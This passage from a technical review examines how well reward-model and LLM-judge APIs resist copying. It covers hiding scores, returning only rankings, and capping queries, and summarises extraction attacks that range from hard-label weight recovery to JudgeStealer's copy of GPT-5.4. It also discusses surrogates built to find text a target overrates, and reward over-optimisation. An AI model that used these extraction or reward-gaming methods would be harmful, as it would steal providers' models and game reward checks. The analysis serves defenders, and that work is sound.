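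| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Fidelity with probabilities | Fidelity with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 392,702 | $388 | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 72.5% | 73.0% |

Hiding the probabilities made the copy at most 1.3 percentage points worse. The number of queries mattered much more. On the yes-or-no questions, 50 times as many queries, at a cost of about $516, raised fidelity from 72.5% to 84.7%. Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding probabilities is not a viable defence.

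The effect was likely small for two reasons. First, the surrogate started from BERT, which was already trained on a lot of text, so it only had to learn the task from the target's answers. Someone copying a reward model can also start from a pretrained language model. Second, classifiers are often nearly certain. Three of the four sample classification answers that Krishna and colleagues print had probabilities of 98.6% or more, and a probability that close to 1 adds almost nothing to the label. Reward scores are spread out more evenly, so hiding them probably removes more information than hiding a confident classifier's probabilities.

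Returning only labels hinders copying more when the copier has poor inputs. Yuan and colleagues started from random noise and used the surrogate to gradually improve the images they sent to the target. When the target returned only its top class with that class's probability, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, fell from 80.8% to 69.6%. On house numbers it fell from 93.2% to 88.8%, and on the two handwriting sets it rose slightly. Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier took about 750 million queries, which would have cost $187,500 at Amazon's prices.

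Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, needed far fewer queries and no probabilities. They trained an image generator alongside the surrogate to produce queries that covered the target's classes evenly. The CIFAR-10 target was 95.6% accurate. With a generator trained only on pictures of random shapes, 8 million hard labels produced a surrogate with 84.5% accuracy, while 20 million soft labels produced one with 91.2%. With a generator trained on real photographs of unrelated objects, the figures were 92.1% and 94.0%. Better inputs reduced the gap between hard and soft labels from 6.7 points to 1.9, even though the soft-label surrogates had more queries. Someone copying a reward model already has good inputs, since realistic prompts and responses are easy to get.

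In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reduced the number of queries to 45,000, again using only labels. Their best CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 96.8% fidelity when the queries were the target's own training images. Against the same target, a surrogate reached 91.8% with similar public photographs and 74.0% with computer-generated images.

They also compiled results from earlier attacks, and every paper that compared probabilities with labels found probabilities more useful. One attack reached 77.3% fidelity from 10,000 sets of probabilities but only 64.2% from 10,000 labels. With 30,000 labels it reached 78.4%, so hiding the probabilities roughly tripled the number of queries needed for similar fidelity. The effect on another attack was much larger. With 100,000 queries, its surrogate was 88.2% accurate when trained on probabilities and 53.6% when trained on labels.

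Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that no current proactive defence, meaning one that tries to prevent copying instead of detecting it, can protect an image classifier from label-only copying. They based this broad conclusion on a narrow test of two defences that change the target's inputs or outputs, and allowed them to alter only about 1% of labels. In most cases the surrogate lost no more than one percentage point. Altering more labels might work better, but it would also give customers more wrong answers.

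Oliynyk and colleagues' most encouraging result for providers is that surrogates often failed to reproduce the target's mistakes. For the target copied with the highest fidelity, the surrogate gave the same answer 98.2% of the time when the target was right, but only 51.4% of the time when it was wrong. For another target, agreement on wrong answers was 21.1%. Both surrogates had the target's architecture and its original training images, which few real copiers would have. A label-only surrogate can therefore look nearly perfect and still be poor at revealing what the target overrates. It's unclear how much hiding the probabilities contributes to this protection, because the researchers didn't run the same test with the probabilities available.

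### Recovering the weights themselves

A surrogate imitates a target's behaviour, usually with quite different internal weights. Cryptographers have shown that labels can be enough to recover the weights themselves. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, worked on ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function. The boundary between two labels, such as "dog" and "car", therefore consists of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches.

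The attack starts with two inputs that get different labels and finds a point on the boundary between them by repeated halving, as in the two-feature example above. It then follows the boundary to a bend, where a unit switches on or off. The angles of the flat pieces on either side of the bend reveal most of that unit's weights, and a second bend caused by the same unit reveals the rest, up to an unknown multiplier. The attack must still work out which side of the bend is the one where the unit is active. Flat pieces tend to be shorter on that side, because an active unit affects later units, so the next bend comes sooner. After recovering one layer, the attack can subtract its effect and move on to the next.

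Carlini and colleagues applied these techniques to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 weights. In their analysis, the computation needed grows only polynomially (as a fixed power of the network's size). The best earlier label-only method would have needed about $2^{256}$ steps for this network, far more than any computer could run.

Later work has shown the attack is harder than this suggests. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that some units in trained networks are almost always on. The number of queries needed to observe one switching grows exponentially with depth, and ignoring such a unit spoils the recovery of later layers. The paper's workaround infers these units' effect from the next layer. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) also points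 out that Carlini and colleagues had looked inside the trained network to test the step that decides which side is on.

The 2026 work runs the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. These networks have four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies agree with them on over 98% of random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up one slow step by several orders of magnitude and extending the attack to LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. All these networks are far smaller than a reward model with billions of weights, but the methods are improving quickly, so size alone may not protect reward models for long.

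A better reason for owners of reward models not to worry is that their models take text as input, while the attack requires submitting arbitrary lists of numbers. The attacker has to place a point extremely close to the boundary and move along it in tiny steps, which text doesn't allow because no word lies a thousandth of the way from "good" to "great". A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, but it takes these lists from a fixed table, so a customer who can only send text can't submit anything in between. An interface that accepted such lists directly would remove this obstacle. The attack also assumes high-precision arithmetic, a known architecture and fully connected ReLU layers. Modern language models have attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another, so their boundaries don't consist of flat pieces.

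### An interface change that worked

Providers have had more success in protecting the last layer of a language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this layer from commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of one) by giving every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The last layer computes all these scores at once from a much shorter internal list of numbers:

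$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the internal list, $W$ is the layer's table of weights and $z$ is the list of token scores. If $h$ has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every possible $z$ is a combination of the same 2,048 columns of $W$. Once someone has collected 2,048 independent score lists, every new list is a combination of those. That number is the length of $h$, and the lists determine $W$ apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

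OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this feature repeatedly to get a probability for every token. They extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

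OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned, which blocked the attack that relied on combining the two. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that an attacker could still recover the scores by adjusting them and watching which token the model chose, but this took more queries. The change was worthwhile because few customers needed the combination it removed. However, it protected only one layer, which can't generate text by itself, and it didn't stop anyone from training a surrogate on the model's text.

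A reward model that returns one score should not have this weakness, though this is an inference from the same algebra, not an experimental finding. The model's last layer also multiplies an internal list by weights, but it produces a single number. A thousand scores form a single row, which looks much the same whether the internal list has 100 entries or 10,000. The copier can't see the internal lists, so it has no equations to solve for the weights.

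Some reward models return several scores, for attributes such as correctness, clarity and safety. Five such scores are far too few to reveal an internal list with thousands of entries, but they reveal more than one score does. A surrogate gets five numbers to learn from for every response, so it can also learn why a response scored badly. If the interface also returns an overall score that is a fixed weighted sum of the five plus a constant, six responses are normally enough to work out the weights and the constant exactly. If the weights vary with the prompt, the copier needs six responses per prompt. A provider that regards this weighting as a trade secret should not return both the attribute scores and the overall score.

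### How long the delay lasts

Hiding scores means a copier needs more queries to train a surrogate that grades well, but it doesn't prevent copying. On other systems, the measured increase was almost nothing for BERT classifiers, about threefold for one attack on image classifiers, and fifty to a hundredfold for linear models. Copying a reward model is most like copying a BERT classifier, because the surrogate starts from a capable language model and the copier has plenty of realistic text. But reward scores hold more information than a confident classifier's probabilities, so hiding them takes more away from the copier. An increase of a few times seems most likely, though only an experiment on reward models could settle the question.

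Even a large increase in the number of answers a copier needs might not do much to prevent copying. JudgeStealer's small copy of GPT-5.4 needed 600 scores. If hiding the scores tripled that number, the copier would need 1,800 answers. A hundredfold increase would make it 60,000, which is still fewer than the 80,000 scores a customer might buy to train a language model directly.

Hiding scores can do more against a copier who wants the target's exact numbers. It prevents the copier from quickly solving for an output layer on top of a public model, and it conceals the scale of the scores and how a provider weights its attributes. If an interface returns only whether a response passes a fixed bar, a surrogate gets no direct information about which of two passing responses is better, so it may be of little use for picking the best of sixteen good drafts. The provider's honest customers can't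 use the interface for that either.

The protection also depends on who sets the pass/fail threshold. Some customers will want to choose their own, because a medical company may need stricter standards than a games company. But a customer who can change the threshold freely can find a response's score to within a thousandth of the full range in ten queries, by setting the threshold each time to the middle of the range where the score could still lie.

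## Returning only rankings or preferences

A provider that hides its scores can still tell customers which of two responses is better, or rank several. Customers can then choose between drafts, while copiers get less information. How much less depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the same query always returns the same answer.

### What order reveals about scores

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what unlimited answers of each kind reveal about a reward. They looked for changes to the reward that leave every answer the same, since such changes can't be detected from any amount of data. Their mathematics concerns agents that act over many steps, but it applies to reward models if we treat a response as one finished sequence of steps.

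Exact scores give the reward model's value for every whole response, but they don't show how much each part contributed. A copier who sees a score of 2.1 can't tell from that score alone which sentence was responsible.

If an interface always prefers the higher-scoring response, its preferences reveal only the order of the scores. They reveal more if it picks the winner by chance, using the Bradley-Terry probability, even though a provider might add randomness to hide information. A copier who asks the same question many times learns the win rate, which converts back into the margin between the two scores just as a reported probability does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that such win rates therefore reveal every score up to a constant.

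If the margin is 1, the better response wins 73.1% of the time, so 1,000 independent repeats of the comparison produce about 731 wins, give or take 14. Converting 717 and 745 wins back into margins gives 0.93 and 1.07, so the copier knows the margin to within about 0.07 (one standard error). Large margins are harder to measure. At a margin of 8, the worse response wins about once in 3,000 tries, so a copier who asks 1,000 times will usually not see it win at all. The copier would have to find responses that score between the two and add up the smaller margins.

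This leak is slow. Solving the earlier example, a reward model with a trained output layer on top of a public language model, took 4,097 exact scores. By the same arithmetic, estimating margins to within 0.07 from random preferences would take roughly four million queries. The copier wouldn't have to repeat any question, because answers about different pairs all help to fit the same weights. Refusing repeated questions, or always returning the first answer, is therefore only a partial fix.

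With few queries, random answers can hide which of two responses scores higher. At a margin of 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 repeats for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A deterministic interface reveals the order of that pair in one query but never directly reveals the margin. With enough repeats, random answers reveal both.

For most providers the deterministic version is still better. When two responses' scores differ by 1, random answers name the lower-scoring one 27% of the time, which is a high error rate for paying customers to accept. A conventional reward model is deterministic unless its owner adds randomness. LLM judges are more likely to be inconsistent, because they often choose their words partly at random and can return different verdicts on the same pair.

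The form of a judge's randomness determines how much it reveals. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact Bradley-Terry pattern, in which mistakes become rarer as the margin grows. If an interface instead reversed a random 10% of its answers, the better response would win 90% of the time at every margin. Repeated queries would then reveal which response was better, but not by how much.

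The claim that rankings reveal only the order of the scores also assumes that the copier knows nothing about how the target computes them. If the copier knows that the scores are a linear function of known features, enough varied comparisons will reveal everything about the scores except their unit of measurement. This is because stretching or squeezing the scores unevenly would preserve their order but break the linear form. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true in some of the environments they study. Returning only preferences therefore delays the copying of a trained output layer but doesn't prevent it.

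Providers should also be careful about comparing averages. A customer may want to know which of two chatbots does better over a batch of responses, and an interface could answer by comparing mean scores. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between random mixtures of outcomes reveal the underlying values up to a unit and a constant, and comparing batches by their mean scores reveals the same information. Suppose one batch contains only response B, which scores 1.4, and the other mixes A, which scores 2.1, with C, which scores −0.3. The mixed batch wins once A makes up more than about 71% of it. A customer who finds that point learns that B's score is about 71% of the way from C's to A's, even though every answer was deterministic and the interface returned no scores.

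### Longer lists carry more

A preference between two responses carries at most 1 bit if ties aren't allowed. A ranking of $k$ responses is one of $k!$ possible orders and gives the preference within each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs.

| Answer | Responses sent | Information, at most | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, no ties | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Preference, ties allowed | 2 | 1.6 bits | 1 |
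| Ranking of three | 3 | 2.6 bits | 3 |
| Best of eight | 8 | 3 bits | 7 |
| Ranking of eight | 8 | 15.3 bits | 28 |
| Ranking of 29 | 29 | 102.8 bits | 406 |

The 28 pairs in a ranking of eight responses carry 15.3 bits of information rather than 28 because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C, so comparing A with C adds no information. Even so, someone who can query only pairwise preferences would need up to 16 carefully chosen queries to sort eight responses.

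The length of the ranked list matters about as much as hiding the scores. Eight whole-number scores from 1 to 10 carry at most 26.6 bits. Returning only a ranking of the same eight responses lowers the maximum to 15.3 bits, a loss of 11.3. Splitting them into four separate pairs and returning only the preferred response in each lowers it to 4 bits, a loss of another 11.3. If the scores have decimals, hiding them removes more information, but the last decimals are of little use to a copier whose surrogate won't be that precise.

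A provider shouldn't limit usage by the number of calls, because a customer allowed 1,000 calls could learn the results of 1,000 pairs or 28,000, depending on whether each call ranks two responses or eight. Counting responses instead reduces this difference from a factor of 28 to a factor of seven, and a low cap on responses per call reduces it further.

Allowing ties also reveals a little about the scores. A tie shows that two scores are close together, which a plain preference never does. Any one pair reveals little, but if the provider declares a tie whenever the margin is below a fixed value, the copier can use that value as a rough unit for measuring larger gaps.

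### Close pairs and coverage

The number of bits returned sets only an upper limit on what a surrogate can learn. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how well a model learns an order from pairwise comparisons depends on the size of the margins and the coverage of the comparisons.

A surrogate orders two responses correctly as long as its error in estimating the margin between their scores is smaller than that margin. An error of 0.5 can reverse the order of responses that are 0.2 points apart, but not of responses that are 3 points apart.

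Coverage, which Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, is about whether the comparisons used in training would expose the mistakes that matter later. If a copier only ever compares excellent responses with terrible ones, the surrogate can get the order of the excellent ones wrong without any training example showing it. Connectivity, written $\lambda$, takes two candidate scoring functions and divides how much their margins differ on the training comparisons by how much the functions differ on the test responses. It then takes the worst case over all such candidates. Their theorem combines the two factors. For any threshold $k$ above zero, with high probability,

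$$\text{agreement on order} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}$$

where $C$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Lowering $k$ counts more pairs as safely ordered, but halving it makes the penalty four times as large. The remedy is more comparisons or better coverage.

One experiment tested the margin effect on a small artificial problem with 16 items. The outcome of each comparison was random, following the Bradley-Terry model. One version replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the gaps between the closest items. Learning the order then took fewer comparisons, and the improvement was largest for the pairs that had been closest. The difference nearly vanished with plenty of data.

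Coverage affected the results of a test on a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Pukdee and colleagues trained an output layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and measured agreement with Skywork on new pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback. Agreement was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% after training on SHP, and 74.0% and 74.8% after training on two datasets that concentrate on safety. The safety datasets had produced larger margins than SHP, but their connectivity was less than a quarter as high. They contained too few of the ordinary comparisons used in the test.

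A ranking-only interface does not let the provider control which cases the copied judgements cover, because the copier chooses the prompts and responses, but it does hide which pairs are close. A copier who buys scores can see that two responses scored 1.41 and 1.40 and give that pair little weight in training. A preference shows only which response scored higher, so the copier cannot tell that the pair was close.

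An interface could reveal still less by naming only the best response in a list. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), shows that this protects the order less than one might expect. They analysed surrogates trained to prefer the best of $N$ responses to another response drawn independently from the same pool. With unlimited data, the surrogate recovers the target's complete order, including the order of responses that rarely or never come first. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, its margin is approximately

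$$r(y)-r(y') \approx N\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F$ is the share of the pool that scores no higher than the response in question. The approximation leaves out a term that stays bounded as $N$ grows. With $N=16$, responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles end up between 10 and 11 points apart, whatever gap the target sees between them.

The surrogate's margins therefore depend on the pool of responses and the length of the list, both of which the copier chooses. This helps a provider keep its actual scores secret. It offers little protection against someone who wants to train a language model, because a copy with the right order and artificial margins may be good enough for that. Margins close to zero slow such training, but the copier can make them larger by sending longer lists.

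As the list length $N$ grows, though, nearly every comparison involves one of the top few responses, and the middle of the range goes unexamined. On artificial data with 131,072 comparisons, surrogates trained on plain pairs beat those trained on best-of-eight answers by up to 10 percentage points. With Skywork as the target, the longer lists never did worse than pairs, and 2,048 best-of-16 answers did as well as 8,192 plain preferences. But the best-of-16 answers required the target to assess twice as many responses, so charging by the response would have removed the copier's advantage.

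### Copying GPT-5.4 from one kind of answer

Sun and colleagues compared the formats with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, as the target. In each test, they made 600 queries with randomly chosen inputs and requested only scores, only preferences or only rankings of three. They compared the results with those of JudgeStealer, their method that requests scores and derives preferences and rankings from them. Nobody has published the same comparison for a conventional reward model.

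In the table, the first figure in each cell is for prompts from Alpaca and the second for prompts from GPT4All.

| What the 600 queries bought | Same exact score | Same pairwise verdict | Same ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 32.5%, 31.5% | 17.1%, 44.6% | 23.5%, 18.0% |
| Preferences only | 2.5%, 14.6% | 83.2%, 75.3% | 37.4%, 34.2% |
| Rankings only | 12.3%, 6.7% | 63.7%, 64.7% | 69.6%, 63.3% |
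| JudgeStealer | 38.3%, 36.1% | 77.1%, 78.3% | 63.4%, 63.5% |

A copier who wants to compare responses evidently doesn't need scores. Preferences alone produced a better pairwise copy than JudgeStealer did on Alpaca, and a slightly worse one on GPT4All. Rankings alone matched or beat JudgeStealer at ranking. If GPT-5.4's owner returned only preferences, it would withhold scores that some customers want and get almost no protection against this kind of copying.

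The surrogate trained on preferences reproduced the scores only 2.5% and 14.6% of the time, but these figures probably overstate how well the scores are protected. Sun and colleagues tested every surrogate on all three formats, including those it hadn't been trained on. The surrogate trained on scores matched only 17.1% of pairwise verdicts on Alpaca, while guessing among the three possible verdicts would match about a third. Scores do contain information about which response is better, but the surrogate hadn't learned to answer that kind of question.

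The same applies to the preference-trained surrogate's score of 2.5%, which is worse than picking a number from 1 to 10 at random. To get scores from such a surrogate, a copier would use it to compare new responses with a few whose scores were already known. To get a ranking, the copier could run the three pairwise comparisons and sort the results. If the surrogate got each pair right 83.2% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 58% of the time, well above the 37.4% it reached when asked for a ranking directly.

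The budgets also differ in how many responses they cover. Six hundred scores cover 600 responses, 600 preferences cover 1,200, and 600 rankings cover 1,800. JudgeStealer thus achieved similar results while showing GPT-5.4 half as many responses as the preference-only method and a third as many as the ranking-only one. Per response, scores were still the most useful, so hiding them does raise the copier's costs somewhat.

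### Search engines and recommenders

Search engines and shops have returned ordered lists without scores for decades, so attempts to copy them may offer further evidence. The results apply only partly to reward models because the systems differ.

A neural search ranker scores how well a document matches a query, much as a reward model scores a response to a prompt. *Order-Disorder* (2022) describes copying such a ranker using only its result lists. The surrogate, built on the language model BERT, is trained on pairs of documents sampled from each list and judged by how similar its lists are to the target's.

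The number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the list. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023), the top 29 documents from each search gave 406 pairs, so 200 searches gave 81,200 training pairs and 6,837 searches gave about 2.8 million. The pairs from one list overlap heavily, but a provider that saw only 200 queries in its logs could easily underestimate how much it had revealed.

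Both search papers describe surrogates built to find text that the target would rank too highly. Hiding the scores therefore doesn't rule out this use, even though it is the one that requires a copy to reproduce the target's mistakes. An owner can't rely on rankings alone to stop people from gaming a reward model.

Recommenders also return lists, but they choose from a fixed catalogue. Yue, He and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work on copying such systems when they wrote *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*. They needed no real customer data, because they could invent user histories and see what the target recommended. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how a surrogate learns from such lists. Training pushes each item's score above those of items lower on the list, and pushes every listed item's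 score above those of a sample of unlisted items.

A short ranked list can reveal a lot because it places every listed item above every unlisted one. If a shop shows its top 10 out of 10,000 products in order, the list gives the order of 45 pairs among the ten and another 99,900 between the ten and the rest. A reward model has no catalogue, so a list reveals only the order of responses the customer sent, but even a small batch yields many comparisons. An interface that receives 20 responses and returns the best three in order reveals the order of 54 of the 190 pairs.

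Later methods try to improve the invented data and the surrogate. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the user histories. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, found that the surrogate's architecture has a large effect, and that one built around the network of links between users and items works best. When the target was LightGCN, a widely used recommender, their method did 17.4% better than methods that had real data. This comparison doesn't show how faithful the copy was, but it suggests that a poor surrogate can make a target look safer than it is.

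*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that training on relative order loses a lot of information and often produces unstable or overfitted surrogates, because it ignores how far apart the items are. The paper uses this argument to motivate its own method, which works with continuous values, so the claim supports its own approach. The argument is still consistent with the mathematics, since a surrogate trained only on order has to get its margins from somewhere other than the target.

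A shop's catalogue also makes copying easier because the same product appears in thousands of lists, and each appearance adds to what the copier knows about it. A reward model almost always judges new text, so its surrogate has to generalise from the content of the texts it has seen. Modern surrogates start as language models that already process text well, which is probably why a few hundred preferences were so effective with GPT-5.4.

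### What honest customers lose

A customer choosing the best of several drafts loses almost nothing when the API returns only rankings or preferences, though they can't tell whether the best draft is any good. A ranking identifies the best draft directly. With only pairwise preferences, a knockout tournament finds the best of 16 drafts in 15 comparisons, while scoring each draft would take 16 scores.

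Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often need only ranks. They can, for example, sample eight responses to a prompt and convert their ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to −1. But every prompt then gets the same spread of rewards, so eight nearly identical responses affect training as much as eight that range from excellent to dangerous, and some of the training goes into differences that hardly matter.

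A ranking also can't settle some choices between strategies. Suppose a language model can be trained either to give response B every time or to give A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C score 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, B is the better choice, because the mixture averages 0.9. If B scored 0.5 instead, the ranking would be the same but the mixture would be better. Skalse and colleagues therefore note that deterministic comparisons are not enough to find the best behaviour when outcomes involve chance.

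Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result for trade-offs across prompts. No training method that uses only wins and losses from comparisons can always pick the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the wording on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though the first is far more valuable.

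In one study, people said how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. Models trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than models trained on preferences alone. Training on the amounts also improved results on standard benchmarks.

Yet the same paper gives a reason to think that hiding a reward model's scores harms developers less than this suggests. Reward models mostly learn their scores from preferences, so a large margin between two replies' scores means that people nearly always agree on which is better, not that the difference is important. Almost everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both pairs can have similar margins. Customers who can't see the margins therefore lose a measure of confidence, but only a rough guide to importance.

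Returning only rankings interferes more with filtering. A company that wants to keep only the good examples from a million conversations needs a standard that applies to all of them, and a ranking within each prompt doesn't supply one. The company could write a reference response for each prompt and keep whatever beats it, but writing a million of them is expensive. Raw scores aren't fully reliable either, since a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt. Many companies filter by raw scores anyway, and they would be the first to object if an API stopped returning them.

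Auditors lose the most when an API returns only rankings or preferences. With access to scores, an auditor can test whether a reward model penalizes a particular dialect by submitting the same content in that dialect and in the standard one, then measuring the gap. If the API returns only deterministic preferences, the standard version wins every pair whether the gap is 0.01 or 2, so the auditor can't tell a trivial bias from a serious one. Rankings would also have hidden one finding from the comparison of one-word answers described earlier, that reward models differ in the scale of their scores.

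An auditor can recover some of this by adding flaws to the favoured version until it loses. If the standard version still wins with a factual error added, the bias is serious, and people outside the field will understand that result more easily than a gap of 0.4 points. But this method takes many more queries and a carefully graded set of flaws. To the provider, a run of near-identical responses with small deliberate changes may also look a lot like an attempt to copy the model.

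## How many answers a useful copy needs

A provider can also cap how many answers each customer gets, whatever form they take. A cap hinders copying only if it is lower than the number of answers needed to make a useful copy. That number depends on how strongly the copier will optimize a language model to score well on the copy.

The best measurements come from studies of over-optimisation, which were not about theft. These studies need a judge that researchers can consult as often as they like, so they use a large, fixed reward model in place of people and train smaller reward models on its preferences alone. The large model is therefore a target and the small ones are surrogates. These experiments are also some of the few that copied conventional reward models.

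### Pushing a language model towards a surrogate

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far developers can push a language model towards a reward model that only approximates human judgement. Paying people for enough comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and always recorded the higher-scoring response as the winner. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The surrogates learned only which response won, not the scores, as they would through the deterministic preference interface described in the previous section.

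Each surrogate then picked the response it scored highest out of $n$ from a language model, and the target scored that response too. As $n$ grew, the surrogate's score for its chosen response kept rising, while the target's score rose at first and then fell.

One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A surrogate with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from ten responses, and the target scored that answer at 0.48. From a hundred responses, it chose a passage about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 but the target scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and from 30,000 responses the surrogate chose a definition of a pothole that the target scored higher than the sponge. Averaged over many questions, the target's score rises and then falls smoothly as the number of responses grows.

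To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard someone is pushing. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $K$, which measures how far the final choice of responses has moved from what the language model would normally write. For picking the best of $n$ it is

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives about 1.8 for the best of 16 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the target's average score, measured from its starting level, closely follows

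$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the surrogate. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If it peaked at the best of 19, for example, all the benefit would be gone by the best of about 8,000.

Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the target's score falls behind the surrogate's. Some of the surrogate's errors behave like random noise, so picking the response with the highest score partly means picking one that the surrogate overrates by chance. This makes the target's score rise more slowly than the surrogate's, but shouldn't make the target's score fall. The fall probably comes from responses unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the surrogate may keep rewarding length where the target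 no longer does.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but required much more divergence. A larger language model gained less from the same surrogate, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence. A copier with a strong language model therefore gains less from a cheap surrogate, but doesn't over-optimise any sooner.

Over-optimisation still affects newer models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models directly on the judgements of several reward models and judges. Models trained on the weakest reward model often won more than 90% of comparisons against their earlier versions, as judged by that same reward model, but some of them lost more than 10 percentage points on standard tests of general ability.

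### The threshold at 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, surrogates of every size were barely better than guessing. A surrogate that always gives each response a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693. After 2,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.686, about the same as for a model that always assigned its preferred response a 56% chance and was right 56% of the time. After 8,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.655, equivalent to about 64% on the same measure.

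Training on the same answers again didn't help. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, far worse than one pass through 8,000. In this experiment, the loss depended on the number of different answers, which a cap controls.

Above the threshold, every surrogate improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. There was weak evidence that surrogates with equal test losses are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that is right, a copier with too few answers can partly compensate by using a larger surrogate.

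A provider shouldn't rely on the figure of 2,000, though. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger surrogates didn't pass the threshold much sooner, and noted that other internal OpenAI results contradicted this finding. In addition, the surrogates were GPT-3 models, which are very old for this field.

### Gain and the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons used to train the surrogate and $K$ the divergence, as above. The gain is how much the target's average score rises when someone optimises against the surrogate. Their law is that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

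$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

If the copier pushes gently, $K$ is smaller than $\ln M$ and more data would hardly help. Data become the limit only when the copier pushes hard enough for $K$ to exceed $\ln M$. Because $\ln M$ grows very slowly with $M$, the law suggests that a cap would do little to stop copying.

The law comes from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the target's scores for them are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the stock relevant. This fraction is the overlap factor, which stands for how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. In this model, no use of the comparisons can achieve a gain above

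$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one limit from $K$ and another from $M$. For the first, note that the language model originally chooses responses without knowing their scores, so the scores of its choices follow the bell curve. A standard inequality from information theory says how much a shift of size $K$ can raise an average. Here it gives, for every positive number $t$,

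$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

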